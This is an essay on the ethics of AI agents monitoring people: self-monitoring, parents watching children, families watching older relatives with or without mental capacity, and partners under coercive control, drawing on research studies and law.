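If consent were all that mattered, the easiest case would be a woman who asks an agent to watch for new mentions of her own name. She knows what she has asked for, nobody has pressured her, and she can cancel the monitoring at any time.

Several tools besides Google Alerts already serve this purpose. With Google's "Results about you", users enter their name and contact details, such as a home address or phone number. The tool alerts them when search results contain those details and lets them request removal. Removal affects only Google's results, so the page stays online. An agent could do the same across more sites and draft the removal requests for the user.

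When a user asks an agent to monitor her own name, the first difficulty is that other people share it. An agent that monitors "Maria Garcia" will find many women, and if it saves everything, it will build files on strangers who have not consented. It could also merge their records, so that one woman's bankruptcy appears in another's report. Adding a town or an employer to the search helps. The agent should also discard any page it identifies as being about someone else, because the user's consent covers only herself.

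A more serious problem is that the user may be lying about who they are. A man looking for his former girlfriend can type "I'm Maria Garcia, tell me whenever something new about me appears online". Maria herself could send the same request, and if the agent believes him, it will dismiss the doubts that should have stopped it from monitoring her.

Some services check for consent before they monitor someone. Have I Been Pwned, which tells people whether their email address appears in leaked data, sends alerts about an address only after someone confirms the request from that address. It also shows the most sensitive leaks only to someone who has proved they control the address. These checks stop most strangers, but not a husband who knows his wife's email password. Checking an identity document would be more secure, but people whose data has already leaked would have to hand over more of it.

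A carefully designed report can help protect the person watched even when the agent cannot check who is asking. "Results about you" searches for pages containing details that the user already has. The real Maria Garcia can learn that her address is exposed, but an impostor who doesn't know the address has nothing to enter. An agent could likewise tell the user that a page shows a home address without repeating the address. An impostor could still open the page himself, or use the tool to test a guess. But a person monitoring her own name rarely needs an agent to tell her where she lives or where she will be on Friday, so the agent has reason to doubt that a user who asks for this is asking about herself.

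Even an honest user who asks an agent to monitor mentions of their own name can end up having it monitor someone else. Suppose a restaurant owner asks for every new mention of himself, and after a month notices that one former waiter wrote most of the complaints. He then asks the agent to report anything the waiter posts. The agent is now monitoring the waiter, so the owner's consent to being monitored is irrelevant. This can also happen without a new instruction, if the agent starts grouping mentions by author and adding notes on who each critic is and where they work.

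Reporting each mention separately would avoid much of this, but the agent should not make it an absolute rule. A woman who receives abuse from a dozen accounts may need the posts grouped by author to show the police that one man runs all the accounts.

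## Parental authority over a child's accounts

A 9-year-old can't give informed consent to an agent that reads her messages every day, because she doesn't understand what it could infer or what her parents might do with the results. If her parents needed her consent, they could never monitor her. Most people think parents may monitor a child her age at least sometimes, and much less by the time she is 16. Parental authority can explain both views, but its limits depend on why parents have it.

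### Where the authority comes from

Parents have a duty to keep their children safe, which requires knowing something about their lives. Levy and Schneier, in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020), consider some parental monitoring essential. They add that parents who give their children much independence often face criticism or punishment, and that women of colour and poorer families are the most affected. A mother who asks an agent for a daily report on her child may be responding to that pressure more than to distrust.

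Parents have more authority to monitor a child than they would have over another adult, because a child cannot yet judge some risks. A 9-year-old might not see why a friendly stranger in a game wants her photograph, so a parent has to judge for her. A duty to protect someone does not by itself include a right to monitor them, so a man who feels bound to protect his adult sister still has no right to read her email.

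A parent's authority over a child's accounts is similar to that of a trustee, who manages money for someone else's benefit. The philosopher Harry Brighouse holds that adults with authority over a child must act in what they believe in good faith to be the child's interests, not in their own (explained in Bagattini, 2025, *Leave them kids alone?*). A father may therefore have the authority to read his daughter's messages to check for bullying, but not to find out whether she prefers her stepfather.

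The law may allow a parent to read everything on a child's phone. In *Against Parental Rights*, Godwin argues that protecting children's interests cannot justify all the rights that parents now have in law, and that those rights are more like property rights. If she is correct, the fact that the law allows this monitoring is weak evidence that a parent ought to do it.

Authority that rests on a child's limited capacity must shrink as that capacity grows, which can happen sooner in some areas than in others. A 16-year-old may deal sensibly with strangers but manage money badly, so her parents could stop looking at her messages while still checking her spending.

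A standing task does not narrow as the child grows up. If a parent sets up a daily summary when a child is 9 and never changes it, the agent will have sent more than 2,500 reports by the time she is 16, and the last will be as detailed as the first. An agent could prevent this by asking the parent to renew the task on each birthday and proposing a narrower version.

### Children's privacy rules

*General comment No. 25* (2021), from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, explains how states should apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child online. It recommends that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity be proportionate and fit the child's "evolving capacities", its term for the gradual growth of understanding and independence.

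The committee is stricter about digital surveillance of children in general. It opposes surveillance that is routine, indiscriminate or hidden from the child, and wants anyone considering surveillance to look for the least intrusive method. But it discusses parents separately and accepts that they may monitor, so its objection to routine surveillance probably doesn't rule out every daily report to a parent. It more likely means that a daily report needs a better reason than an occasional look.

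Bagattini criticizes the general comment for not explaining when protection may override privacy, or how much a child's view should count when adults disagree with it. The criticism is fair, because a parent deciding whether to read a 12-year-old's messages needs more guidance than the word "proportionate" provides.

The UK's Children's Code, which sets standards for online services, is more concrete about secrecy. Under ICO's *Parental controls*, a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity or location must give the child an obvious sign, such as a lit-up icon, whenever monitoring is active. This applies at every age up to 17. The recommended explanations change as the child grows:

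- From 6 to 9, audio or video tells the child that a parent can see where they are or what they do online.
- From 10 to 12, the child also gets material on privacy rights to use without a parent.
- From 13, the material explains the balance between the parent's rights and the child's.

The ICO says persistent parental monitoring may weaken children's sense of private space, and with it their sense of who they are. When a child turns 18, it expects services to remove parental controls automatically and tell both parent and child.

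These rules govern services, and a parent's own agent could easily bypass them. If it signs in with the child's password from the parent's computer, no icon appears on the child's phone. The agent could still serve the rule's purpose by telling the child what it checks and who gets the report. *Assessing parent privacy awareness and coping appraisals* describes parental control apps that do the reverse, hiding themselves while intercepting messages, much as stalkerware does.

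### Mathiesen's case against monitoring

The philosopher Kay Mathiesen argued in 2013 that parents should not monitor their children's internet use, even openly. As Bagattini explains, she defends a child's "pro tanto" right to privacy from parents, a right that always counts but that weightier reasons can override.

1. Children already have some ability to make choices and form relationships, and they need to develop more.
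2. Privacy respects the ability they have and helps it grow.
3. So children have a pro tanto right to privacy from their parents.
4. Parents violate this right if they routinely check what a child reads, writes and receives online.
5. General worries about the internet are not weighty enough to override the right.
6. So parents should not routinely monitor their children's internet use.

Privacy plausibly helps children develop. If a mother reads every message, her daughter never has to decide what to tell her, and the mother can't find out whether her daughter would tell her when something is wrong.

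People who put protection first can deny that young children have this kind of right. Brighouse distinguishes welfare rights, such as rights to food and safety, from agency rights, which are rights to decide for oneself. He thinks children have full welfare rights but acquire agency rights only as they develop. Until then, their views are "consultative", so a parent must listen to them but makes the decision. On this view, if a 9-year-old begs her mother not to read her chats, her mother must consider the request but may refuse it.

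Two other philosophers whom Bagattini discusses think this is too lenient on parents. David Archard objects that consulting children in this way only helps adults gather facts and gives no weight to the child's opinion itself. Kalle Grill argues that the reasons for respecting a choice are the same for children and adults, though they may be weaker for a child. Overriding a child is therefore always morally regrettable, even when it is right. Grill's view fits ordinary experience better. A mother who reads her daughter's diary because she fears abuse, and finds nothing, may have done the right thing and still owe her daughter an apology.

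The protective reply is more convincing against the fifth premise. Some dangers to a 9-year-old are grave, and she may not notice them in time to ask for help. But this justifies only the monitoring that reduces those dangers. If a father is worried about strangers, he can block messages from people his daughter doesn't know, without reading what her friends write.

Bagattini proposes letting children's independence grow in stages. He borrows from Philip Pettit, who considers a person dominated when someone else can interfere in their choices at will and with impunity. On this account, a parent who monitors secretly and without a clear aim dominates the child, but one who monitors openly, for a good reason, and in a way the child can challenge does not. A 9-year-old might challenge open monitoring by asking for privacy during a sleepover, while a 16-year-old could negotiate what the agent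 reports and when it stops monitoring.

One objection to applying Pettit's theory to families is that they depend on love and care, while the theory was about citizens and states. Bagattini answers that the theory only sets limits on care. A more serious problem is that parents judge every challenge to their own decisions, so a child could object each month and lose each time. Bagattini accepts that giving a child a feedback form is no real check on power, which requires the parent to give way sometimes.

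Monitoring can also increase a child's freedom, which Mathiesen's argument leaves out. In the five households in *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026), remote monitoring let children go farther from their parents and let caregivers leave home for short periods. But one child turned away from a camera, covered the lens and asked for it to be switched off. One caregiver kept the cameras covered or disabled until they were needed. These cases show that the same camera can give a child independence while taking away privacy, though five households are too few to show how common either experience is.

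Mathiesen's conclusion is about right for most 16-year-olds, who can recognise many dangers and have a lot to keep private, but it is too strong for most 9-year-olds.

### Whether parents learn more by watching or by listening

The protective argument for monitoring assumes that it makes children safer. Stattin and Kerr's *Parental Monitoring* (2000) challenged the evidence that seemed to support this assumption. Many older studies had found that teenagers whose parents knew more about their lives got into less trouble, but those studies hadn't measured how the parents found out. Among 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, the parents' knowledge came mainly from what the children chose to tell them.

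*The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* reports a similar result from a later project that followed young people over time. Teenagers' willingness to tell their parents things was the strongest predictor of what the parents knew, and was also linked to better mental health and less risky behaviour. Setting rules helped prevent crime. Parents' questions had no similar benefit and could make things worse for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents.

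Monitoring might work even when a parent learns nothing from it. A boy who expects his father to check where he is may leave a party early, whether or not his father looks. Monitoring could also lead teenagers to talk more, an indirect effect that Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009) discuss. *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* argues that researchers shifted their focus from monitoring to knowledge because of an assumption that neither theory nor evidence supports.

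Children are also least likely to tell their parents about some of the most serious dangers. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts had never told their parents. It also cites a study of more than 6,000 young people in which increased parental monitoring predicted a lower risk of self-harm. This is good evidence for monitoring teenagers for signs of suicide risk, but not for reading everything they write.

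Most of this research concerns parents' questions, rules and supervision, which take effort and which teenagers usually notice. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) covers monitoring that is closer to what an agent does. It reports an October 2024 survey of 525 Dutch parents, each paired with their adolescent child. The adolescents' average age was 14.

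| What the parent tracked | Parents who ever did so | Parents who did so at least several times a week |
|---|---|---|
| School performance | 96.4% | 48.0% |
| Finances | 90.1% | 13.1% |
| Location | 65.7% | 29.1% |

Most of the teenagers accepted the tracking, although about a quarter said location tracking was not okay. More frequent tracking was weakly associated with more overprotective parenting. The researchers found no robust link between tracking and teenagers' anxiety, depression or frustrated need for autonomy. They did not ask about phone use, which they suspect teenagers consider more private than grades or spending. So the findings do not show that teenagers who accept a parent checking their grades would also accept an agent reading their messages.

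Researchers were already studying children's views of phone-monitoring software in 2018, when Ghosh and colleagues published an evaluation of app reviews. Digital Wellness Lab cites the evaluation and notes that privacy can become a point of contention. Reviews are a useful record of complaints but a poor guide to how many children object, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. The Lab also cites a 2021 study of popular parental control apps, 54% of which had no way for parent and child to negotiate the rules.

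Correlations cannot show whether monitoring caused any of these outcomes. Confiding in parents may keep children safer, but children with little to hide may also confide more, and a warm home could lead to both confiding and good behaviour. Finding no link doesn't rule out an effect either. If tracking helped some of the Dutch teenagers and hurt others, the average effect could be close to zero. Parents may also track more when a child is already struggling, which would hide any benefit.

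Following the same families for years can show which change came first, but another event, such as a divorce, may still have caused both. A better test would randomly assign willing families to different kinds of report and then ask the children as well as the parents how things went.

### Transcripts, summaries and alerts

An agent could show a parent all of a child's messages, send a daily summary, or send an alert only when it finds signs of serious danger. The appropriate option may be different for a 9-year-old than for a 16-year-old.

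| Report | For the 9-year-old | For the 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Reasonable for a short time after a specific scare, such as contact from an unknown adult | Hard to justify without evidence of serious danger that a narrower check would miss |
| Daily summary | Reasonable if it covers apps, new contacts and time spent, and the parent goes through it with her | Reasonable only for matters she has agreed to share |
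| Alerts at signs of serious danger | Useful, but she also needs an adult nearby and limits on who can contact her | The best default, if she knows what will trigger an alert |

Full transcripts expose other children as well, such as a friend who writes about her parents' divorce. A summary can reveal more in practice than a transcript. A busy father might never find one line about a crush among 400 messages, but an agent that summarises the day could put it at the top. A summary for a 9-year-old should therefore leave out the content of conversations unless it indicates danger.

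Alerts reveal the least to the parent, although the agent still has to read everything. The agent will also make mistakes. If it reads 200 messages a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will send about seven false alarms a year, probably far more than the number of real emergencies. A parent may start to ignore the alerts, or repeatedly question a child about song lyrics and jokes. The agent may also miss something, and the lack of alerts may then falsely reassure the parent.

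The evidence on suicide-risk alerts to parents is encouraging but limited. Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 American parents who had recently received one from MMGuardian, an app that scans children's messages, social media and browsing. For 32%, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. About seven in ten saw it within five minutes. Most parents thought the alert had brought them closer to their child, but about a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them. Nearly a third responded by limiting the child's access to a phone or other device, which a child could take as punishment for being unhappy.

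The study included neither the children nor parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, so it cannot show how often the alerts were wrong. Nobody outside the company had checked the system's accuracy. The parents had received an average of 15 alerts since subscribing, and at least one had received 200.

AI companies faced the same choice when they built parental controls for their chatbots. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting parents and teenagers link their ChatGPT accounts by invitation. Parents could set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation, but could not read the conversations. OpenAI could notify a parent if its systems and human reviewers found signs of a serious safety risk to the teenager. A month later, Meta announced that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI characters, which is closer to a summary.

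OpenAI's design suits a 16-year-old well. The invitation tells her that the controls exist, and her parents learn about a crisis without learning about everything else. She can unlink her account, but her parent gets a notice if she does. Her privacy from her parents depends partly on letting strangers at the company review some of what she writes. The design does less for a 9-year-old, since ChatGPT requires users to be at least 13.

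ChatGPT's controls concern what a teenager tells a chatbot, so they mostly avoid exposing what her friends say. A parent's own agent with the teenager's password can read what her friends tell her, so it should share less with the parent than the chatbot companies do.

### Watching the other parent through the child

Suppose a 9-year-old's parents are separated, and she spends half of each week with each of them. Her father asks an agent for a daily summary of her tablet. The agent reports that she watched cartoons, but also that her mother has a new boyfriend, that he stayed until Sunday, and that they went to look at a house in another town.

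The father's authority over his daughter does not extend to her mother. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that a child's privacy may be vital when parents are in conflict over her care, and that technology can reveal a child's location to a potential abuser. If the mother has moved to escape the father, their daughter's location also reveals the mother's. Taking the tablet away would not be an ideal solution, because the girl may use it to call her father, and the committee also values digital contact between children and separated parents.

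The agent can test each piece of information by asking whether the father would still want it if it revealed nothing about the mother. He would want to know that a stranger had been messaging his daughter, but he would probably lose interest in which car was outside the mother's house. The agent should leave out the mother's visitors, messages and plans, and should not report the girl's location while she is with her mother, except in an emergency.

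The case is harder if the father fears that the boyfriend hits his daughter. He can reasonably ask for an alert if she writes that someone has hurt or frightened her, wherever she is staying. A diary of the boyfriend's visits would be much more intrusive and would not show whether he had hurt her. Child protection services or a family court can investigate the household and hear from the mother.

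### When a parent must not know

Most parents who ask for a summary of their child's friendships mean no harm, but an accurate summary could leave a gay 16-year-old boy homeless if his parents have said they would throw out a gay son. A speaker in proceedings published by openparliament.ca argued that young people need privacy from their parents, particularly while they explore gender and sexuality. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that monitoring may keep children from contacting a helpline, and that online counselling services should not have to get a parent's consent.

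An agent usually can't tell which homes are dangerous for a child, so it should leave sexuality, gender identity and contact with counsellors out of its routine reports for every family. If it left these topics out only when it suspected danger, the omission itself could expose the child.

Alerting a parent can also harm the child. Suppose a boy writes to a friend that he wants to die because his father might discover his secret. The agent could tell a parent about the risk of suicide without giving the reason, but his father may then demand the phone and read the messages. It would be safer to alert another adult whom the boy chose when the family set up the monitoring, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. If his life is in immediate danger and neither that adult nor the emergency services can reach him in time, the agent should alert a parent anyway and reveal as little as possible.

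Alerting the parent would be wrong if the parent were the source of the danger. If a girl writes that her father beats her, an alert to him could lead to another beating, so the alert should go to someone who can protect her.

The study of MMGuardian alerts provides little evidence about children who hide their sexual orientation or gender identity from their parents. Burke and colleagues relied on parents to describe their children, and the parents identified 13% as transgender or gender diverse and about half as heterosexual. Children who had successfully hidden their identity would be misdescribed in the data, and their parents could not report how an alert might harm them.

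## Care for older relatives and the capacity to decide

Parents have authority over a child because the child can't yet make some decisions, but adult children don't gain the same authority over their parents when they grow old. A woman of 85 who walks with a frame and forgets names is still presumed able to run her own life, so her daughter doesn't have a right to monitor her on the basis of kinship alone.

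Some older people lose the ability to make certain decisions, and someone else then has to make them. Laws on mental capacity set out when that happens and who takes over.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. An unwise decision is not enough to show a lack of capacity. Others must take all practicable steps to help the person decide. The Act's official notes suggest finding a place where the person is comfortable, or asking an expert to help them express their views. A daughter who wants to set up an agent might explain it at the time of day when her mother is most alert, and show her a sample report.

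Under the Act, people lack capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a short guide, stresses that an assessment concerns a specific decision at a particular time. A diagnosis of dementia therefore doesn't settle whether someone has capacity. A man may understand a daily message telling his son that he is up, but not what software could infer from a year of his bank payments. He can then agree to the message but not to software analysing his payments.

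Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work just as well. If a father keeps leaving the gas on, an automatic shut-off valve may solve the problem without a camera in his kitchen.

A proxy decision is one that a person is entitled to make for someone who cannot make it. People in England and Wales can choose an attorney while they still have capacity by signing a lasting power of attorney, which covers either money and property or health and welfare. If there is no attorney, a court can appoint a deputy, who may be a relative, a friend or a professional, according to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Carers without either role may provide everyday care if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the care is in the person's best interests.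 That might allow a son to put a sensor on his father's door, but it would not entitle him to log in to his father's bank account.

California has similar rules. Its Probate Code presumes capacity, and states that someone with a mental or physical disorder may still be able to marry, sign contracts and make medical decisions. A relative who wants broad authority must ask a court for a conservatorship, which the court may grant only if it finds that nothing less restrictive would protect the person.

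A watcher who tells an agent "I have power of attorney" has not said what the power covers or whether it is in effect. It may cover the person's finances but not the use of cameras. In England and Wales, a power over health and welfare takes effect only once the person can no longer make the decision.

### The mother who refuses

Suppose a woman of 82 has fallen twice at home. Her daughter offers to have an agent report on her mother's movements each day, and the mother understands the offer and declines. The daughter may think this decision is foolish, and she may be right, but her mother is entitled to make it.

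The daughter has interests too, because she lies awake worrying and drives over at midnight. She may say that she can't keep visiting every day, or ask for a phone call each evening instead. But her worry doesn't entitle her to monitor her mother secretly, or to make her mother consent to monitoring by threatening to put her in a care home.

Adult children can also misjudge what their parents understand and want. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 American women who lived alone and received meals at home, and ten of their adult children. All ten children doubted that their mothers would understand how the devices worked, yet every mother could explain what each one collected and who would see it. The ten mothers and their children also differed in what they would consider using, now or later:

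| Technology | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When a mother and her child disagreed about a device, it was always the child who favoured it. Three children were already considering a camera and thought it would not affect privacy, but their mothers strongly objected to cameras on privacy grounds.

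The sample was small, the women were responding to descriptions of devices they had never used, and the meal service had invited only clients without signs of cognitive decline. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well people with dementia would understand monitoring. But nine of the ten children were confident that they could talk their mothers into accepting it, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted," which is a reason to be cautious about a mother's agreement.

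One mother wanted to be able to take forbidden food from her own fridge. Many worried about keeping romantic relationships private, and one, who was in love, said some families would disapprove of a relationship with another woman.

People may feel differently about monitoring once they have lived with it. *I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 30 people with mild cognitive impairment who had spent a year with a motion-tracking sensor in their living rooms. Most were positive, and some felt safer because somebody was watching over them. Others stopped walking around undressed or wore thick coats indoors, although the sensor captured only silhouettes. The researchers interviewed only people who had completed the year, which probably made the answers more favourable. Still, a daughter whose mother is unsure could offer a month's trial that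 her mother can end at any time.

### The father who agreed last year

A man with early dementia told his son last year that an agent could follow his spending and whereabouts. If he can still make that decision, his answer today replaces the one he gave last year. The son should ask him again and keep asking as the illness progresses, because his father may change his mind while he can still decide.

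If the father has since lost capacity, last year's agreement becomes evidence of what he would want. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone deciding for him must consider his past and present wishes, especially relevant statements he wrote while he had capacity. The Act also lets people make binding advance decisions, but only to refuse medical treatment, so his advance agreement to monitoring is not binding.

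The weight of the father's advance agreement depends on how specific it is. "Do whatever you think best" gives the son little guidance. A more useful agreement might allow the son to know if his father is out after dark, keep his father's purchases private unless a payment exceeds £500, and name a sister who can stop the agent. It could also cover what to do if the father later objects, which is the hardest case for any advance agreement.

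### The father who cannot understand the question

A man with advanced dementia may be unable to consent to monitoring or refuse it in the full sense, but he can still show whether he is willing to put up with it. This willingness is often called assent, and a carer has to keep looking for it, because he may ignore a sensor for months and then start pulling it off the wall.

His resistance should carry weight, but it should not be a veto. Some people with dementia remove anything unfamiliar, including a tracker that could help someone find them on a winter night. Yet his distress is itself a harm, whatever he understands, and his resistance may express a lifelong dislike of being watched or an objection to something the son could easily change, such as a flashing light.

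If the father resists, his son should look for an alternative his father tolerates better. If none works, the son may continue monitoring only when the danger is serious and likely and the monitoring reduces it. Fear that his father will get lost in the cold could meet that standard, but not curiosity about how he spends his afternoons.

Relatives sometimes explain home sensors vaguely to avoid resistance. For *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues studied three English councils and interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, 16 family or informal carers and three people who had sensors at home. One family told a relative with dementia that the sensors were property alarms because they wanted to avoid confusing her. Saying "this lets us know you're up and about" would have been just as simple and more truthful.

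Another carer had installed cameras and said that the woman would be "mortified if she knew". The family had told her about them, but the carer doubted that she understood. The carer's remark that she would be mortified is good evidence against the cameras, because it shows that she would object to them, given her own values.

A remote agent may miss a person's resistance to being monitored. If a man unplugs a sensor because it frightens him, the agent receives only a gap in the data, which a flat battery would also cause. Somebody who visits him has to find out what caused the gap.

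### Whether monitoring makes older people safer

Most of these arguments for monitoring assume that it prevents harm. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) report the best test of this among people with dementia in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*. They randomly assigned 495 people in England to either a full package of suitable devices, including reminders and safety monitors, or smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. People with the full package entered care homes at a 16% lower rate, but the plausible range ran from 37% lower to 12% higher, so the trial did not show that the devices kept people at home longer.

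In the full-package group, 12 people moved into care because of safety concerns, compared with four in the other group. The numbers are small, but the devices may have revealed risks that relatives or staff then felt unable to accept. People in the full-package group also rated their own quality of life lower after two years, though their carers' ratings did not differ between the groups. The devices installed often did not match those that assessors had recommended, so better provision might have helped more.

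*Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 people in and around Berlin who had motion sensors and a fall-detecting necklace with 708 similar people who did not. The result was also disappointing, as the two groups had similar numbers of emergency contacts and hospital stays over a year. *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomized trial with 130 people in Australia and found a small gain in quality of life after six months. By twelve months the difference was no longer statistically significant, though the pandemic may have affected the later results.

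Monitoring did better in a trial where help was close by. Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues (2025) tested night-time cameras in three French nursing homes (*Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*). Residents with the cameras averaged 0.24 serious falls a year, compared with 0.49 for the others. Staff could reach a fallen resident quickly and then work out how to prevent the next fall. But they knew which rooms had cameras, which may have affected how they recorded falls. A wider review, *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, concluded that the evidence from hospitals and care homes does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries.

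Studies have therefore not shown that monitoring at home makes older people safer, although it may help when trained people can respond at once. These studies tested sensors and cameras, not general AI agents. An agent might interpret the data better, but a daughter who lives two hours away would still have to find someone to help.

### False alarms and silence

The Berlin system produced 1,897 alarms, of which half were accidental and 22 were emergencies. In *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) monitored 48 people with low incomes and chronic illnesses in the northwestern United States, most of them for six months. Their system sent 4,719 alerts about changes in routine, and 93% needed no action. Health workers and nurses stepped in 72 times, usually to give advice or listen sympathetically.

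Relatives and friends answered fewer than 8% of the alerts, while community health workers answered 78%. If a family sets up an agent without such workers, the people it alerts may soon stop reading its messages.

False alarms also affect the person they are meant to protect. *Designing for dignity*, an ethics paper, describes a fall detector in a Californian woman's home that kept bringing social services to her door unannounced, until someone switched it off. A participant in the study by Fritz and colleagues asked for alerts to her support person to stop, saying "I don't want to alarm her!" Another had symptoms but took the lack of alerts as a sign that she was well, although the researchers had told participants not to draw that conclusion.

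Monitoring can help families even if it prevents no falls. A carer interviewed by Wherton and colleagues no longer had to make routine check-in calls, and used the time to organise medical appointments and transport. But the people monitored by Fritz and colleagues much preferred a phone call from a nurse or health worker to an automated message. A daughter who lets an agent replace her evening call may save time but lose the part of the arrangement her mother valued most.

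### Wellbeing checks and supervision

A relative can use the same data to check on someone's wellbeing or to supervise them. A wellbeing check shows whether the person is all right and prompts the relative to get in touch if not. Supervision shows what the person does, spends or says, often so that the relative can correct it.

| Source | Wellbeing check | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | She was up by ten | When she got up, ate and bathed, and who visited |
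| Bank account | A payment far larger than usual | Everything she bought |
| Phone location | She has not come home tonight | A map of every trip |
| Messages | She has not answered anyone since yesterday | What she wrote, and to whom |

A wellbeing check can gradually become supervision. Wherton and colleagues interviewed a son who used door sensors for reassurance. He noticed that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes, rang her, and learned that she had wanted to see who was passing. He told her not to do it again, although he thought the real problem was that she was lonely.

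Participants in *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* wanted few notifications, ideally only when something departed from the usual pattern. That keeps reports short, but the agent must still learn the person's whole routine, and the departure may be what the person wants to keep private. For example, if a widow spends a night with a new partner, the agent would report her empty bed as unusual.

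The agent could contact the mother first and tell her daughter only if the mother doesn't reply. Fritz and colleagues' system worked roughly this way, but participants answered fewer than one in ten alerts themselves. A phone call would probably work better than a text message.

An agent can also use information to help someone without passing it on. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults talked with an AI assistant over three days. They were generally more comfortable with the assistant using their data to support them than with it sharing the data with clinicians or care partners. The finding is exploratory, but it suggests that an agent could remind a mother about her pills without sending her daughter a record of the ones she missed.

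Supervision is sometimes justified. If a father with dementia has repeatedly sent money to a fraudster and can no longer understand the risk, his attorney may need to see every payment. This doesn't give the attorney a reason to read the father's letters to an old friend.

### Relatives who monitor to take control

A son who asks for reports on his mother's spending may want to protect her from fraud or to preserve his inheritance. Abuse by relatives is common enough that an agent can't assume he wants to protect her. Acierno and colleagues surveyed 5,777 Americans aged 60 or over by telephone for the National Elder Mistreatment Study (2010), and 5.2% reported current financial abuse by a family member. The survey left out people too cognitively impaired to answer, so it provides little evidence about those who may be easiest to exploit. It also doesn't show how many of the abusers monitored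 their victims.

Monitoring could help a controlling relative maintain power over an older person. An alert about unusual payments might expose a fraudster, but it might also reveal to a controlling son that his mother has paid a lawyer to change her will. A list of her visitors can show him which friend to turn away. Formal authority doesn't remove the danger, because the person who holds power of attorney may be the one stealing from her.

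Monitoring can also protect people from abuse or neglect. Some relatives in the English study used sensors to check how long paid carers stayed, and one complained after finding dirty dishes and seeing from the sensors that visits to the kitchen were very short. Some home care workers were uneasy about this monitoring. But sensors are unlikely to protect a mother from abuse or neglect by her son if they report only to him.

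Abuse would be harder to hide if financial alerts also went to a second person, ideally someone the mother chose who does not stand to inherit. The agent should also leave her contacts with lawyers, doctors, banks and adult protection services out of its routine reports. If her son asks to be told whenever she speaks to his sister, he is asking about her relationships, which he rarely needs to know about to keep her safe.

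## Closeness and power between partners and former partners

A parent may monitor a child who can't yet judge some dangers, and a person with power of attorney may make decisions for a man with dementia who can no longer make them himself. Neither reason applies to a husband who asks an agent for a nightly report on his wife. She can make her own decisions, and marriage doesn't give him the authority to make them for her.

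A husband seems to have some claim to know about his wife's life because they are close. Most partners know where the other works, whom they see and roughly what they spend, and a wife who never mentioned any of it would seem to be hiding something. But a husband normally knows these things because his wife tells him or because they live together. Similarly, a close friend may reasonably feel hurt at not being told about an illness, but has no right to read the medical records.

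Closeness does give the husband access to his wife's devices and accounts. Levy and Schneier point out in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* that the people closest to us know the answers to our security questions, can reach our devices and may have power over us, so protections that work against strangers often fail. The husband can pick up an unlocked tablet from the kitchen table, or reset a password because he knows the name of his wife's first pet. He also understands more of what the agent finds. A stranger would learn almost nothing from a report that she spent forty minutes on a particular street, but her husband may know that her sister's divorce lawyer works there.

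The design of an account can also give one partner power over the other. Levy and Schneier describe attackers who have authority over their victims, sometimes by law and sometimes only because of how a system works. If the family phone plan is in the husband's name, the phone company treats him as the customer, and an agent connected to his account has no obvious reason to treat him differently. His wife may also depend on him for money or housing, which makes it harder to object to him than to a stranger.

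### Monitoring as a means of control

In coercive control, monitoring lets one partner enforce rules on the other. The sociologist Evan Stark, who popularised the term in a 2007 book, argued that assaults are often only one part of abuse, alongside isolation and control of everyday life. If a woman's partner demands that she be home by six, an agent can check every evening. Once she knows it does, she may hurry home even on days when her partner never opens the report.

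England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or family member a crime in 2015, and later extended the offence to former partners who live apart. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim, such as fear of violence on at least two occasions or distress that substantially affects her daily life. This focus on the pattern is well suited to judging monitoring, because a nightly message asking whether she is home may be kind or threatening depending on the marriage.

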